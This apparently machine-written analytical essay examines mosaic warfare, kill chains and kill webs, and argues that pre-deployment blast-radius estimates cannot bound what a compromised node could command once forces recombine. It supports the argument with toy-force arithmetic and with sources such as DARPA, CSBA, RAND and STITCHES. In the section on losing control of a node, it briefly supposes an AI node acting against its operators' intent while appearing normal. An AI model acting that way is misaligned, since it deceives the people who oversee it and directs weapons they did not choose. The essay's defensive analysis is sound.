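# Mosaic Warfare, Dynamic Kill Webs and the Limits of Blast-Radius Estimates Made Before Deployment

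## What a blast-radius estimate measures

In computer security, the blast radius of a machine or an account is everything an attacker could harm or misuse after taking control of it. Engineers estimate it before deploying a system, mostly to decide which parts to keep apart. Military planners make similar estimates for armed forces, because radars, headquarters and weapons now share networks, and taking over one can have effects far away.

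A blast-radius estimate starts from a map of what connects to what. That map is harder to draw in advance for the kind of force the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has proposed in its mosaic warfare concept, in which sensors, commanders and weapons would find their partners during the operation. The question is whether an estimate made before such a force deploys can put an upper limit on what one hostile part could order the others to do.

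The network's nodes are its sensors, weapons, command posts, relays and software services. A node is compromised when it is under hostile control or, if it is an AI system, when it acts against its operators' intent.

### The kill chain

Militaries use their nodes to complete kill chains, which run from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force divides a kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The first four names go back to 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force Chief of Staff, predicted that it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

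Heather Penney explains the steps in a policy paper for the Mitchell Institute (2023), an air-power think tank. Finding means watching a wide area for possible targets, with sensors suited to the kind of target. A satellite that passes over occasionally will probably miss moving vehicles that a loitering drone with the right radar would catch. Fixing means locating the object precisely enough to attack it and confirming that it is hostile. Tracking keeps the location and the identity linked. If a radar loses a manoeuvring target even briefly, its operators must identify the contact again before they can go on.

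In the target step, someone chooses which aircraft, ship or launcher will attack and which weapon it will use. The engage step is the attack, which may need data both before and after launch. For example, a radar-guided AIM-120 missile receives target updates over a datalink during the first part of its flight. In the last step, sensors check the result so that commanders can decide whether to strike again.

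One aircraft can sometimes do all of this alone, and Penney gives the F-35 and the B-21 as examples. More often several nodes share the work, and if each step has only one node, losing a single node or datalink can end the mission. Most steps pass information along, but in the target step somebody directs a weapon, so a compromised node that can influence that step can do a kind of harm that a compromised camera cannot.

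### Losing a node and losing control of it

In *Cyber Risk to Mission Analysis* (2025), David Alberts of the Institute for Defense Analyses and Jimmie McEver of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory sort cyberattacks by their effect on a mission. An attack on availability blocks access to a system, as when a flood of traffic disables a command post while forces are deploying. An attack on integrity corrupts information that people still trust; their example is a logistics database altered to show fuel depots in the wrong places. An attack on confidentiality exposes plans to the enemy.

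A blast-radius estimate needs different calculations for a node that fails and a node that an enemy controls. A command post that goes silent leaves its units without orders, while one that an enemy controls can seem to work normally and send those units orders the enemy chose. An AI node acting against its operators' intent would resemble the second case, since its messages would come from the expected place in the expected form. This possibility is relevant to Air Force plans because the service intends its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the force, to be an AI-powered system for command and control.

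Existing tools lean towards the first kind of calculation. John Garstka, director of the Pentagon's Cyber Warfare Directorate, described one of them, Dagger, in *Model-Driven Wargaming and Cyber Risk to Mission Assessment* (2024). Dagger shows how the loss of a computer system affects the military tasks that need it, and it lets analysts ask "What happens if this system, server, or facility goes down?" That question is useful for a lost node, but it leaves out what the node could do while still running under an attacker's control.

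### Contact, dependence and authority

Two nodes in a network can be related in at least three ways. One may be able to send the other messages, may need its data, service or support, or may have a recognised right to give it tasks. People often confuse these relationships. A forum paper from the Mitchell Institute (2023) attributes part of the confusion about command and control to the habit of conflating it with related functions. A blast-radius estimate will contain the same confusion if its map does not distinguish the three kinds of link.

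Military organizations often deliberately put people in contact with units they have no authority over. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), "direct liaison authorized" lets a subordinate consult another command directly but gives him no power over it. An officer with "coordinating authority" can require units to consult one another but cannot make them agree, and takes unresolved disputes back to whoever appointed him. A commander can also have authority over units he cannot contact, as when jamming cuts him off from them.

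Garstka recounts two incidents in which operators depended on a system that had no authority over them. Both involved the notices that warn pilots of hazards along their routes. In November 2022, a cyberattack corrupted data in a commercial tool for managing these notices, and its maker, the Boeing subsidiary Jeppesen, took it offline. Jeppesen had no authority to direct aircraft, but Omni Air, a civil airline that flies passengers for the Pentagon, delayed and cancelled flights because it no longer had notices it could trust. The outage lasted about 14 hours and held up some 1,100 passengers.

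Two months later an input error degraded the Federal Aviation Administration's own notice system. The agency halted departures across the country for the first time since September 11, 2001, and airlines cancelled about 1,300 flights. Military airlift continued because the Pentagon had a separate notice system. Both outages hit the same kind of service, and the military effect depended on who used it.

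Authority has the most formal vocabulary of the three. The joint definitions stand in Joint Publication 1, Volume 2, and the Air Force restates them in its 2025 doctrine:

- Operational control is the authority to organise and employ subordinate forces, assign them tasks, set their objectives and give whatever direction the mission requires, leaving aside logistics, discipline, internal organisation and unit training.
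- Tactical control covers only the detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres within the operational area, as far as an assigned mission or task needs it.
- Support is a relationship in which one force aids, protects, complements or sustains another, and commanders use it where neither kind of control fits.

Operational control includes tactical control. An air commander in a joint operation usually holds operational control over the Air Force's own units and tactical control over the aircraft that other services make available. Plans can also delegate some of these authorities to subordinates for a limited time and under stated conditions.

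The relevant relation here is tasking authority, the recognised right to give a unit a task. A node's command reach is the part of its blast radius made up of units that would act on an order the node can issue or cause to be issued. Command reach usually follows the formal command relationships, though some cases don't fit neatly.

A list of formal control relationships would miss people who direct forces without commanding them. For example, the crew of an airborne warning and control aircraft (AWACS) guides fighters towards their targets. The U.S. Air Force calls this "battle management" rather than "control", because control is an authority that one commander delegates to another. The fighter pilots still follow the crew's directions, on the understanding that the crew has a commander's backing, so whoever took over the aircraft's radios and consoles could steer fighters. Direct support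 raises a similar difficulty. A unit in direct support answers the supported force's requests without waiting for its own commander to pass them on, so a false request can move it about as well as a false order.

False information is another borderline case. A compromised sensor might report a target that does not exist, and a commander might order an attack in response. If the commander weighs the report before deciding, the sensor has misled someone who depends on it, and the damage counts towards its blast radius but not its command reach. If the order follows automatically from the report, the sensor has in effect caused the order. Which description is right depends on how much the report is checked before the order is given, and that can vary from unit to unit.

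The gap between what a node can contact and what it can command may well widen. In the Mitchell Institute's *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026), Major Gregory Galey argues that the Air Force should share information tightly across the whole force while distributing decision-making among subordinate commanders. In such a force, almost every node could communicate with almost every other, so a map of communications would show very little about who could give orders to whom.

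### Three controllers and twelve shooters

The differences can be counted in a small imaginary force with three controllers, A, B and C. Each controller has 2 sensors and 4 shooters, so the force has 6 sensors and 12 shooters, or 21 nodes in all. All the nodes share one radio network. Each controller may task only its own sensors and shooters, and these assignments are fixed for now.

Suppose an enemy takes over controller A, which can send a message to all 12 shooters. Only A's own four shooters depend on it for targets, and only those four would act on its orders, so its command reach is 4 of the 12 shooters. If the enemy had destroyed A instead, those four would have stood idle while the other eight fought on.

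A compromised sensor under A can also send a message to all 12 shooters, and A's 4 shooters depend on its reports, but it cannot task any of them. Its command reach is 0 as long as A checks each report before acting on it.

### From a map to a number

To estimate any of these quantities before deployment, an analyst lists the nodes, draws the links between them, and follows the links outward from the node assumed lost. The result depends mostly on which links are drawn. Controller A reaches all 12 shooters through radio links but only 4 through tasking links.

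For large networks, the third step uses matrix arithmetic. The network is written as a table with a 1 wherever node i links directly to node j and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of nodes, multiplying the result by the original table gives the three-step routes, and so on up to a chosen number of steps, K. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) applies a version of this to office networks, where attackers hop from one computer to the next. Each entry in its final table is the probability that an attacker on one machine can reach another within K hops, and the paper derives a blast-radius estimate from that table. It also averages the entries between distinct machines into a single score from 0, where movement through the network is almost impossible,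 to 1, where it is easy.

An average of that sort can mislead about command. The example force has 21 × 20 = 420 ordered pairs of distinct nodes, and only 18 of them are tasking links, 6 for each controller. Scoring the force on those links gives about 0.04, close to the best possible score, but one compromised controller still commands a third of the weapons. The score is low because the sensors and shooters, which make up 18 of the 21 nodes, do not task other nodes.

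Military versions of the map cover more than computers. Garstka's "mission stack" runs from organisations and their missions down through weapon systems and networks to the power and transport infrastructure of bases and of the commercial world outside them. For his directorate's war games, analysts spend about seven months researching and modelling the systems. Four months of planning follow, so the model is already months old when the week of play begins. Assessment takes another six months.

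### Estimates, snapshots and bounds

Let g be a configuration of the force, meaning the full list of who may task whom at a given moment, and let R(i, g) be the number of shooters that would act on node i's orders in that configuration. A snapshot is the value of R in the force's configuration at one moment. A static estimate is the value of R in a configuration that planners wrote down before deployment. A bound is a number B such that R(i, g) ≤ B for every configuration g the force may take.

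A static estimate can be correct on the first day without being an upper bound for later. The estimate for controller A is 4 shooters, and an inspector who counted them on the first morning would find 4. If an order that afternoon placed a fifth shooter under A, the morning's count would still have been correct. The estimate is also a bound only if no permitted configuration gives any controller more than 4 shooters. Fixed assignments meet this condition. Without it, the only bound is 12, the total number of shooters in the force, which is known without any analysis.

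Air operations already work with something like a daily snapshot, the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions and normally covers 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, preparing an order takes 72 to 96 hours, and staffs usually have five at various stages. After an order is published, officers may still divert aircraft from low-priority targets to ones that have just appeared, or hand a mission to another part of the joint force. A map drawn from the published order would therefore be a good guide to the start of the day but could become less accurate later.

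Accidents also change the configuration. Garstka's account of NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, describes how the attack wiped nearly all of the domain controllers at the shipping company Maersk. These servers map the company's network and set its basic access rules. One in Ghana survived because a local blackout had disconnected it. An analyst who had traced the network's links the week before would have counted that server among the losses. An unplanned connection could as easily have made the damage larger than estimated.

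Alberts and McEver partly address this by recommending that a force prepare four plans for the same mission (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) that rely on different computer systems as far as possible, and that commanders switch between them as systems fail. Each plan has its own critical assets, so each needs its own estimate. The largest of the four estimates is an upper bound if the force always follows one of the four plans.

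## From kill chains to mosaic forces

Mosaic warfare is a proposal for commanders to combine their units during combat into arrangements that mostly were not written down in advance, rather than choose from a short list of prepared plans. The idea grew out of older ways of linking sensors to weapons.

### DARPA's 2017 announcement

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office presented mosaic warfare to about 300 entrepreneurs and inventors in Arlington, Virginia, in August 2017. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017) begins its case for the concept with the cost and slow development of military systems. Other countries could by then get components comparable to those in American satellites, stealth aircraft and guided weapons, often on the open market. New military systems sometimes took decades to develop, so their electronics could be out of date on delivery.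 The office wanted to link cheaper, simpler units as a conflict unfolded, the way an artist builds a picture from tiles. Dan Patt, the office's deputy director, said that an enemy might destroy some of the tiles without preventing the intended effect.

Patt contrasted this with the "system of systems", a set of platforms that one contractor designs to work together in a fixed configuration. Attempts to make such designs more flexible usually relied on a common technical standard. He objected that standards are slow and expensive to negotiate, and that each one excludes whatever its drafters did not foresee. DARPA would instead build tools that let a force make "trusted connections between known entities" as it needed them. An assessor could still list the entities before deployment, but many of the connections would not exist yet.

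Much of this was familiar from "network-centric warfare", which Garstka and Arthur Cebrowski had set out in 1998. Its goals included communications everywhere and adaptable kill chains. *Distributed Kill Chains* (2021), a study for the RAND Corporation by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, notes that these goals closely match those of mosaic warfare.

In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) argue that mosaic warfare differs from network-centric warfare mainly in who makes the decisions. Network-centric warfare relies on senior commanders who can see a whole theatre and communicate with every unit in it. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to make that impossible, so they propose that junior commanders direct whichever forces they can still reach, with software to help them plan.

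DARPA funded both attempts to test its idea, the CSBA study and RAND's research. Patt had moved from DARPA to CSBA by the time he co-wrote its study. Both teams were open about the limits of their tests.

### Self-contained units and linked systems

Clark and colleagues divide the development of kill chains into four steps. In the oldest arrangement, one unit carries everything it needs to complete the chain. A warship finds a target with its own radar, its officers decide what to do, and it fires its own missile. Because the ship does not rely on other units, an enemy has few communications to jam. Before it sails, an assessor can list every sensor, every weapon and everyone with authority to fire, because they are all on board. The Mitchell Institute's *Scale, Scope, Speed, Survivability* (2023) still treats advanced fighters that can complete a chain alone as crucial for the near and middle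 term.

In a static system of systems, one unit's data guides another unit's weapon through exchanges that engineers have defined in advance. Separating the sensor from the weapon extends range, since a ship can then fire at something that only an aircraft can see. An assessor therefore has to count not only the ship but also the aircraft, the datalink and whatever else the shot depends on. This longer list can still be complete, because the engineers had to write it to build the system.

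### The Navy's chain for missiles over the horizon

The US Navy built a system of this kind in its Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air project (NIFC-CA). The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying cruise missile until it is near its target, so a ship's own radar detects it late. In a 1994 experiment called Mountain Top, the US military used a network of a mountaintop radar, other sensors and fire-control equipment to intercept a cruise missile. The Pentagon began a formal effort in 1996, and the Navy gave the project its present name in 2002.

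O'Donoughue and colleagues describe the version for ships. A radar aircraft, the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, detects the incoming missile, and a network called Cooperative Engagement Capability carries the data to a ship. The ship's Aegis fire-control system then launches an SM-6 interceptor and guides it to the threat. The Navy also designed chains that start from aircraft and from land. It settled on a common data format early so that every component could read the others' data.

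The first ships with the system deployed in March 2015, 13 years after the project began. Part of the delay came from waiting for components such as the E-2D, which was not ready until 2014. The engineering also left little room for error, because one missile has to hit another in flight. O'Donoughue and colleagues recall the Scud missile that killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran in 1991, after a software fault had put a Patriot battery's timing off by about a third of a second.

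The original NIFC-CA design had a second airborne sensor, JLENS, an Army radar carried by a tethered balloon. In 2015 one of the balloons broke loose and dragged its cable across Maryland and Pennsylvania, and the Army suspended the program. O'Donoughue and colleagues credit NIFC-CA's survival to the Navy's decision to run it as an integration project. A formal acquisition program would probably have had to review its requirements after losing a component, but NIFC-CA had no formal requirements. They add that the E-2D did much the same job as JLENS, and that cancelling the SM-6 or the Cooperative Engagement Capability would have done far more damage.

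Even a static chain can therefore change after an assessor has mapped it. NIFC-CA changed through a program decision, which leaves time to redraw the map before the next deployment. Additions are slow too, because the Navy has to test and certify each new capability before it joins the network. An assessor could ask in advance what would happen if an enemy took over an E-2D and sent false tracks, since the engineering documents list the aircraft and the ships that use its data.

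### Kill webs and mosaic forces

In a kill web, each step in the chain has several possible sensors, command nodes or weapons, and staffs choose a combination before the mission starts. The assessor can still list the parts but no longer knows which combination the force will use.

How serious this is depends on whether somebody has written the combinations down. DARPA's plan, which O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduce from a 2018 briefing, also has four stages but divides them differently. It starts with linked chains such as NIFC-CA, which would belong to CSBA's second step, and leaves out self-contained units. Its third stage is an "adaptive kill web" in which operators pick from a predefined set, and DARPA lists the static "playbook" as one of its drawbacks. But a closed playbook helps an assessor because it gives a bound, as the four plans that Alberts and McEver recommend do, though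 the work grows with the number of entries.

A mosaic force would recombine during the mission. Clark and colleagues would replace a pair of fighters with one fighter that directs a group of missiles and small drones. Even a simple drone could act as a sensor, decoy or relay, and switch roles in flight. Some members of the team might be far away, such as a cyber unit or analysts studying commercial satellite images.

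The assessor no longer has a list of combinations either. A unit's role, the data it needs and the commander it answers to could all change after the estimate. Similarly, Clark and colleagues expect procurement requirements for such a force to be hard to set long before deployment, because the mix of systems will depend on what is available, the threat and the commander's task. The assessor could still list the units, the matching software and any rules that restrict what the software may pair.

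Testing becomes harder for similar reasons. The Navy checked NIFC-CA's chains one at a time, mostly during live firings that the component programs had to pay for anyway. O'Donoughue and colleagues doubt this would be enough for a mosaic force, which would have many more possible chains and might gain new parts later. They suggest that testers may have to accept some unexpected behaviour and find a way to bound its risk. Such a bound would cover how often something goes wrong, but not how many units one hostile node can direct.

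### The case for recombining forces

Supporters of mosaic warfare argue that it would make a force harder to disable. When a destroyer sinks or a fighter crashes, the force loses sensors, weapons and the crew's judgement all at once. If the same functions are spread over many cheap units, an enemy has to destroy far more targets to stop every kill chain.

Clark and colleagues also expect a mosaic force to adapt better. In their example, an enemy has bought ballistic missiles to keep American aircraft carriers at a distance. A mosaic force could attack without the carriers, using drones as well as missiles launched from submarines and uncrewed vessels. As evidence, they cite the Second World War, when each new radar or radio-navigation device tended to have a shorter useful life than the last because the other side found a countermeasure sooner. A force made of simpler units could take on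 new equipment with fewer modifications.

The most distinctive claim is that a mosaic force can confuse its enemy. Clark and colleagues borrow from the military theorist John Boyd, who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They assume that modern sensors will detect almost everything, so they argue that it is best to disrupt the orienting step, when the enemy tries to make sense of what he sees. If units can combine in thousands of ways, the enemy has to prepare for all of them or accept gaps. Supporters writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine compare the units to LEGO blocks and present the concept as a response to China's doctrine of "systems confrontation", which aims to disable the links that hold an opposing force together.

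A complete list of the combinations a force might use would help its own assessors compute its blast radius, but it would also help an enemy plan a defence. A force that cannot produce such a list is unpredictable to both. Clark and colleagues warn that an adversary might read a confusing deployment as preparation for an attack and strike first, and that allies might take it for a lack of resolve. They would therefore keep most of the existing ships and aircraft and shift about 10 per cent of procurement spending to smaller units, which often lack the endurance to travel far or stay long without help.

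RAND's *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) tested parts of the case with a simpler tool, a standard game-theory problem in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. The mosaic side could exploit an opponent that had to commit its force in large pieces, but this advantage shrank as the forces grew. It lasted at any size only when there were several kinds of capability and the battlefields responded to them differently. Random breakdowns reduced the size of the force but did not remove the advantage.

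This result covers lost nodes but not captured ones, because a unit that breaks down gives no orders. O'Donoughue and colleagues come closer to addressing capture when they recommend testing whether a mosaic force can withstand the "failure or compromise" of its parts, but their proposed experiments switch off a random share of the units.

Their other case study, a comparison with the human immune system, does include a captured channel. Immune cells of many types fight infections without direction from the brain, and they keep working when some of them die. Sometimes too many rush to one place and damage healthy tissue, a reaction called a cytokine storm. O'Donoughue and colleagues suggest a military equivalent in which an enemy sends American forces to the wrong place by injecting false messages into the command system. The comparison is loose, since the immune system only defends and a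 mosaic force would also attack. It can help identify ways such a force could fail, but not how likely those failures are.

### CSBA's wargames

Clark and colleagues tried out the concept in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, a US task force helped the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, the task force confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, it had to weaken a network of enemy radars, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

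Two US ("Blue") teams played each scenario with forces of about equal overall capability. The Traditional team had the force that current plans would produce and organised its planning much as staffs do today. The Mosaic team divided its smaller units among three planning cells, each with a simplified version of the matching software, which CSBA calls the machine-enabled control system.

A planner typed in the tasks, with their priority, timing and acceptable risk. The software then ran a kind of auction, in which each available unit "bid" for tasks according to how well it could do them, and offered the planner three complete plans. Planners who disliked all three could not write their own and had to change the task orders and run the software again.

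The Mosaic teams planned faster than the Traditional team and started more actions at once. In the third game they reached their objectives after two phases, while the Traditional team was still trying to destroy long-range launchers in the last phase. The Mosaic force lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

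Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions favoured the Mosaic teams. They assumed that engineers had already solved the four main technical problems: supplying scattered units, keeping them in communication, building the matching software and making the units sufficiently autonomous. They also assumed that all the Mosaic units could exchange data with one another, although the games included enemy jamming. The three Mosaic cells together had more people than the Traditional team, which may explain some of the extra actions. Part of the speed came from the software, and a Traditional team with a good modelling tool might have narrowed the gap.

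The enemy side, "Red", followed a script. The organisers sometimes altered it in response to the Blue teams' moves, but no live commander was trying to predict what the Mosaic force would do next. The games therefore could not show whether the force's complexity would confuse an opponent, which is the central claim for the concept. Clark and colleagues recommend repeating the games with a live enemy team.

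The players accepted most of the software's plans, usually with little questioning or analysis. Clark and colleagues take this partly as evidence that commanders could learn to trust such a system. They also think the simplified game contributed, because the software had no detailed model of combat and could not explain how a proposed group of units would fight. Each plan came with a single score for its expected merit, and the teams relied on it even though it did not truly measure capability.

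The players' habit of approval affects command reach, because if planners approve nearly everything, the units in practice carry out the software's choices. None of the three scenarios put the software or any unit under enemy control, so the results don't show whether planners would have noticed a hostile plan.

### What the complexity score measures

To compare the teams, Clark and colleagues gave each group of units a complexity score, the natural logarithm of the number of different kill chains that the group's sensors, command nodes and weapons could form. An increase of about 2.3 in the score means ten times as many possible chains. In the third game, at least three quarters of the Mosaic groups scored higher than three quarters of the Traditional ones.

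The example force from earlier, with 3 controllers, 6 sensors and 12 shooters, shows how the score relates to command reach. Under its fixed assignments, each controller can combine 2 sensors with 4 shooters, which gives 8 chains per controller and 24 in all. The number rises if the controllers share their sensors, their shooters or both.

| Arrangement | Possible kill chains | Complexity score | Shooters without a controller if A is destroyed | Command reach of A if compromised |
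|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignments | 24 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Any controller can use any sensor | 72 | 4.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Any controller can task any shooter | 72 | 4.3 | 0 | 12 |
| Both | 216 | 5.4 | 0 | 12 |

Sharing sensors and sharing shooters produce the same score, so an assessor could not tell from the score alone which kind of sharing was involved. Only sharing shooters increases what a hostile controller could command, so a force can become more confusing to an enemy without giving any one controller more weapons.

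The last two columns show a harder choice. When any controller can task any shooter, destroying A leaves no shooter without a commander, which is the resilience that supporters want. But it also lets a compromised A give orders to all 12, unless a rule limits how many shooters a controller may task at once. RAND's experiments with random failures would show the added resilience but not the added danger.

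### What exists now

In 2020 Clark and colleagues wrote that the systems needed for mosaic warfare did not yet exist. DARPA's four-stage plan included no working example for its last two stages. Its example of linked chains, NIFC-CA, was in service with the fleet, but engineers had defined and tested each of its chains in advance.

The concept is also hard to pass from DARPA to the armed services, because a vision this broad is harder to hand over than a single program or technology (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, 2021). DARPA's announcement named six existing research programs, on subjects including battle management, communications and the integration of different systems. A service could adopt a product of this research, such as STITCHES, which lets systems with incompatible data formats exchange messages, and still fight with fixed command relationships. A service's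 use of a DARPA tool is therefore weak evidence that it has a mosaic force.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2025 that experts credited the Air Force with progress in integrating its own kill webs but thought some problems remained. Linking systems across services is a further task, and as of RAND's study, NIFC-CA did not work with Air Force systems.

Chinese researchers have followed the American work closely. In a July 2026 study for the US research organisation CNA, Welch, Broyles and colleagues examined a large and fairly recent body of writing by analysts with ties to China's military and security institutions. Almost half of the articles acknowledged government or military funding. The analysts discuss both NIFC-CA and mosaic warfare, treat kill chains and webs as American ideas, and look for ways to apply them to China's needs. Some mathematically model the nodes in a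 kill web, and others run simulations to measure how well a web performs or experiment with generating new webs.

Welch and colleagues use the term "kill mesh" for a network with so many possible paths that algorithms have to choose among them. They describe a mesh as more resilient than a web but possibly less predictable. That description would also fit a mosaic force. The Chinese writers want future webs to organise and repair themselves, so China may also find it difficult to list configurations in advance.

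Most of this research is still conceptual. Welch and colleagues found some patents and technical development, but no detailed account of the Chinese military using kill webs in operations. The lack of such an account is limited evidence, since journals seldom publish sensitive operational work. Statements from the US Department of War and Space Force leaders suggest that China is further along than its publications indicate. One stated aim of the research is to better identify the sensors, communications and command posts that matter most in an opponent's network. An enemy who could do that would know better which nodes were worth taking over.

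## How dependencies change during an operation

In a mosaic force, the data, services and support that each node needs from others change during the mission. Units replace those the enemy has destroyed, messages take new routes around jamming, and people connect systems that were not designed to work together. Replacement units and spare routes already exist when the force deploys, so an assessor can at least ask about them, but a new connection may not appear in any earlier document.

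### Replacing a lost unit

In the example force, suppose an enemy destroys one of controller A's two sensors and A begins to use reports from one of B's. Tasking authority does not change, because B still tasks the sensor and A still tasks its own four shooters. But eight shooters now depend on a sensor that used to serve four. An enemy who took over that sensor could feed false targets to two controllers instead of one, and an estimate made the day before would have included only B's shooters.

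Replacing a lost node also puts more work on the nodes that survive. *Network Adaptations under Cascading Failures for Mission-Oriented Networks* (Moore, Cho and Chen, 2019) models a military network in which each task has a fixed workload that its nodes share equally. If a task has a workload of 12 and four nodes, each carries 3. When one node fails, the other three carry 4 each, and a node that can manage only 3.5 has to leave one of its tasks. The nodes still working on that task then have more to do, so failures can spread to tasks that never used the lost node. To stop the spread, a task group can recruit a node with spare capacity.

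Moore and colleagues simulated a network of 200 nodes, with up to ten tasks per node, and ran each case 1,000 times. The number of surviving nodes that could still contact one another did not fully determine how many tasks the network completed. The simulated tasks were abstract and could happen in any order, according to Security Magazine's *Adaptation Is Key to Determining Network Resilience in Cyberattacks, Study Finds* (2020). The steps of a kill chain must happen in order, so a real force may be more fragile than the simulated one.

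Recruitment also creates a security risk. In the model, a recruited node gains a link to every member of the group it joins, and a compromised node can infect the nodes it is linked to. If nobody has noticed that an enemy controls a node, sending it to help another group gives the enemy a way into that group.

### Sending messages by another route

In a mesh network, nodes pass on each other's messages, so a message blocked on one route may get through on another. When DARPA (2021) announced its Mission-Integrated Network Control program (MINC), it described existing military networks as manually and statically configured. MINC was to produce software that finds routes across whatever radios and networks are available and prioritizes the information the mission needs most. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported a later $9.5 million order to Peraton Labs for work due to finish by February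 2025.

Rerouting changes which relays a controller depends on. If jamming cut controller C off from two of its shooters, C's orders might travel through one of B's sensors, which had no link to those shooters an hour earlier. An enemy who controlled that sensor could delay or block the orders, but could alter or forge them only if the shooters did not cryptographically check who wrote them.

An assessor could allow for this before deployment by treating all 21 nodes as possible relays for every message. That would overstate what each node could do at any one time, but it would include every route through the force's own nodes.

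### Connecting systems that nobody designed to connect

Two military systems with different data formats need software to translate between them. Tim Grayson, then head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, told Breaking Defense that writing this software by hand becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. Programmers would have to write and test a translation for each pair, and 10 systems form 45 pairs, 20 form 190 and 100 form 4,950. With a common standard, each system needs only one translation, but everybody has to agree on the standard first.

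DARPA's STITCHES tool avoids both problems by reusing translations. *STITCHES* (Fortunato, 2016), a briefing on the DARPA-funded research, explains the method. Engineers describe each message their system sends or receives as a list of fields, such as the time, the area covered and the objects detected, and store these descriptions in a shared graph. When the engineers of two systems agree on how to convert one field into another, they add the conversion to the graph as a link, without asking anyone else's permission. To connect two systems that have no direct conversion, the software searches for a path through the graph and combines the conversions along it.

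In Fortunato's example, a sensor, a tracker and a display each have their own clock. The tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and the display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a conversion from the tracker to the display, so the software derives one through the sensor. It adds 17 to the tracker's time to get the sensor's, then subtracts 36 to get the display's, which is therefore the tracker's time minus 19.

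STITCHES then generates and compiles a program that translates messages as they pass between the systems. If engineers cannot alter an old system, the program runs on a separate computer, and the link then depends on that computer too. Fortunato estimated that preparing a system for the tool would take days and each new combination of prepared systems would take hours. By 2020 Grayson put the time at about 45 minutes for combinations that military operators had chosen to challenge the tool.

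A map drawn from design documents would not show the link between the tracker and the display, because the link did not exist until somebody asked for it. No existing office has an obvious duty to record it, either. Grayson told FedScoop that STITCHES "falls in the seams" between existing systems and the offices that manage them. The office in charge of a radar keeps documents about the radar, but may never learn that another unit has connected it to something new.

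The tool's users must write a specification that names every system in a combination and every connection between them, and the generated software blocks interfaces that the combination doesn't use. An assessor who reads the specification therefore knows exactly which links the tool will create. But users may write it less than an hour before they need the combination, long after a static estimate is finished.

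A specification can also include backups. Fortunato gives an example with two radars and two trackers, which allow four routes to one display. All four appear in the specification, so an assessor can check each one. STITCHES switches between them only when a person or another program sends it a message. Whoever can send that message can change which radar the display depends on.

STITCHES has been used in at least one large demonstration. *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), published by the tool's developer, DARPA, describes an Air Force exercise with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. An early form of matching software recommended which units should respond to incoming cruise missiles, and STITCHES carried the messages between machines. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force later took over the tool from DARPA as a fielded system. The Air Force has since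 announced plans to pay Lockheed Martin to improve the tool's "operational maturity", which suggests that the work is unfinished.

The consulting firm Deloitte describes an early operational use of STITCHES that connected a radar warning receiver, a radio and an air-launched munition so that the munition could receive updates in flight. If the munition follows those updates without checking them, whoever controls the receiver can steer the munition. A new data link can therefore extend a node's command reach even though nobody has given the node any authority.

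The Army has begun a similar effort. In 2026 it brought 600 participants from 50 companies to Fort Carson, Colorado, to open up interfaces between its existing systems, according to Federal News Network's *Army asks its vendors to ‘jailbreak’ their own systems* (2026). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said this would allow configurations "that could never work together before". The Army publishes the interfaces in a shared marketplace. An assessor could use the marketplace to learn which systems units can connect, but not which ones they will connect.

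### Counting the combinations

As counted earlier, the example force can form 24 chains under fixed assignments (a complexity score of 3.2) and 216 if any sensor, controller and shooter may combine (a score of 5.4). *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (2022) measures a force's capability using a count of similar chains.

Losing one sensor removes a sixth of the chains whether assignments are fixed (4 of 24) or the whole force shares its units (36 of 216). But with fixed assignments, the four shooters that relied on that sensor have only one sensor left, while with sharing every shooter still has five. The total number of chains is therefore a poor guide to how well a force survives a loss unless the assessor also counts how many alternatives each shooter has.

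If each of the 12 shooters can answer to any one of the three controllers, there are 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 ways to assign them. A planner writes down one of these before deployment. In 195,825 of them, about 37 per cent, controller A has more than the four shooters assumed in the static estimate. If the 6 sensors can also change controllers, the total rises to 3<sup>18</sup>, or about 387 million.

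A computer could still check all of these, but not the 10<sup>50</sup> possible assignments for a force of 50 shooters and 10 controllers. A large number of assignments does not by itself rule out a bound. In the smaller force, no assignment can give A more than the 12 shooters that exist.

### The order of contacts

These counts treat each configuration separately, but an operation passes through many in sequence. Suppose controller A can send messages to B only from 10:30 to 11:00, and B can send messages to C only from 10:00 to 10:30. A map combining all the morning's links would show a path from A through B to C, but no message could take it, because B's link to C has closed by the time A's link to B opens.

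With the hours swapped, A can reach B from 10:00 to 10:30 and B can reach C from 10:30 to 11:00. B can keep A's message and pass it on when the link to C opens. A snapshot at any moment shows only one of the two links, so no snapshot shows the path from A to C.

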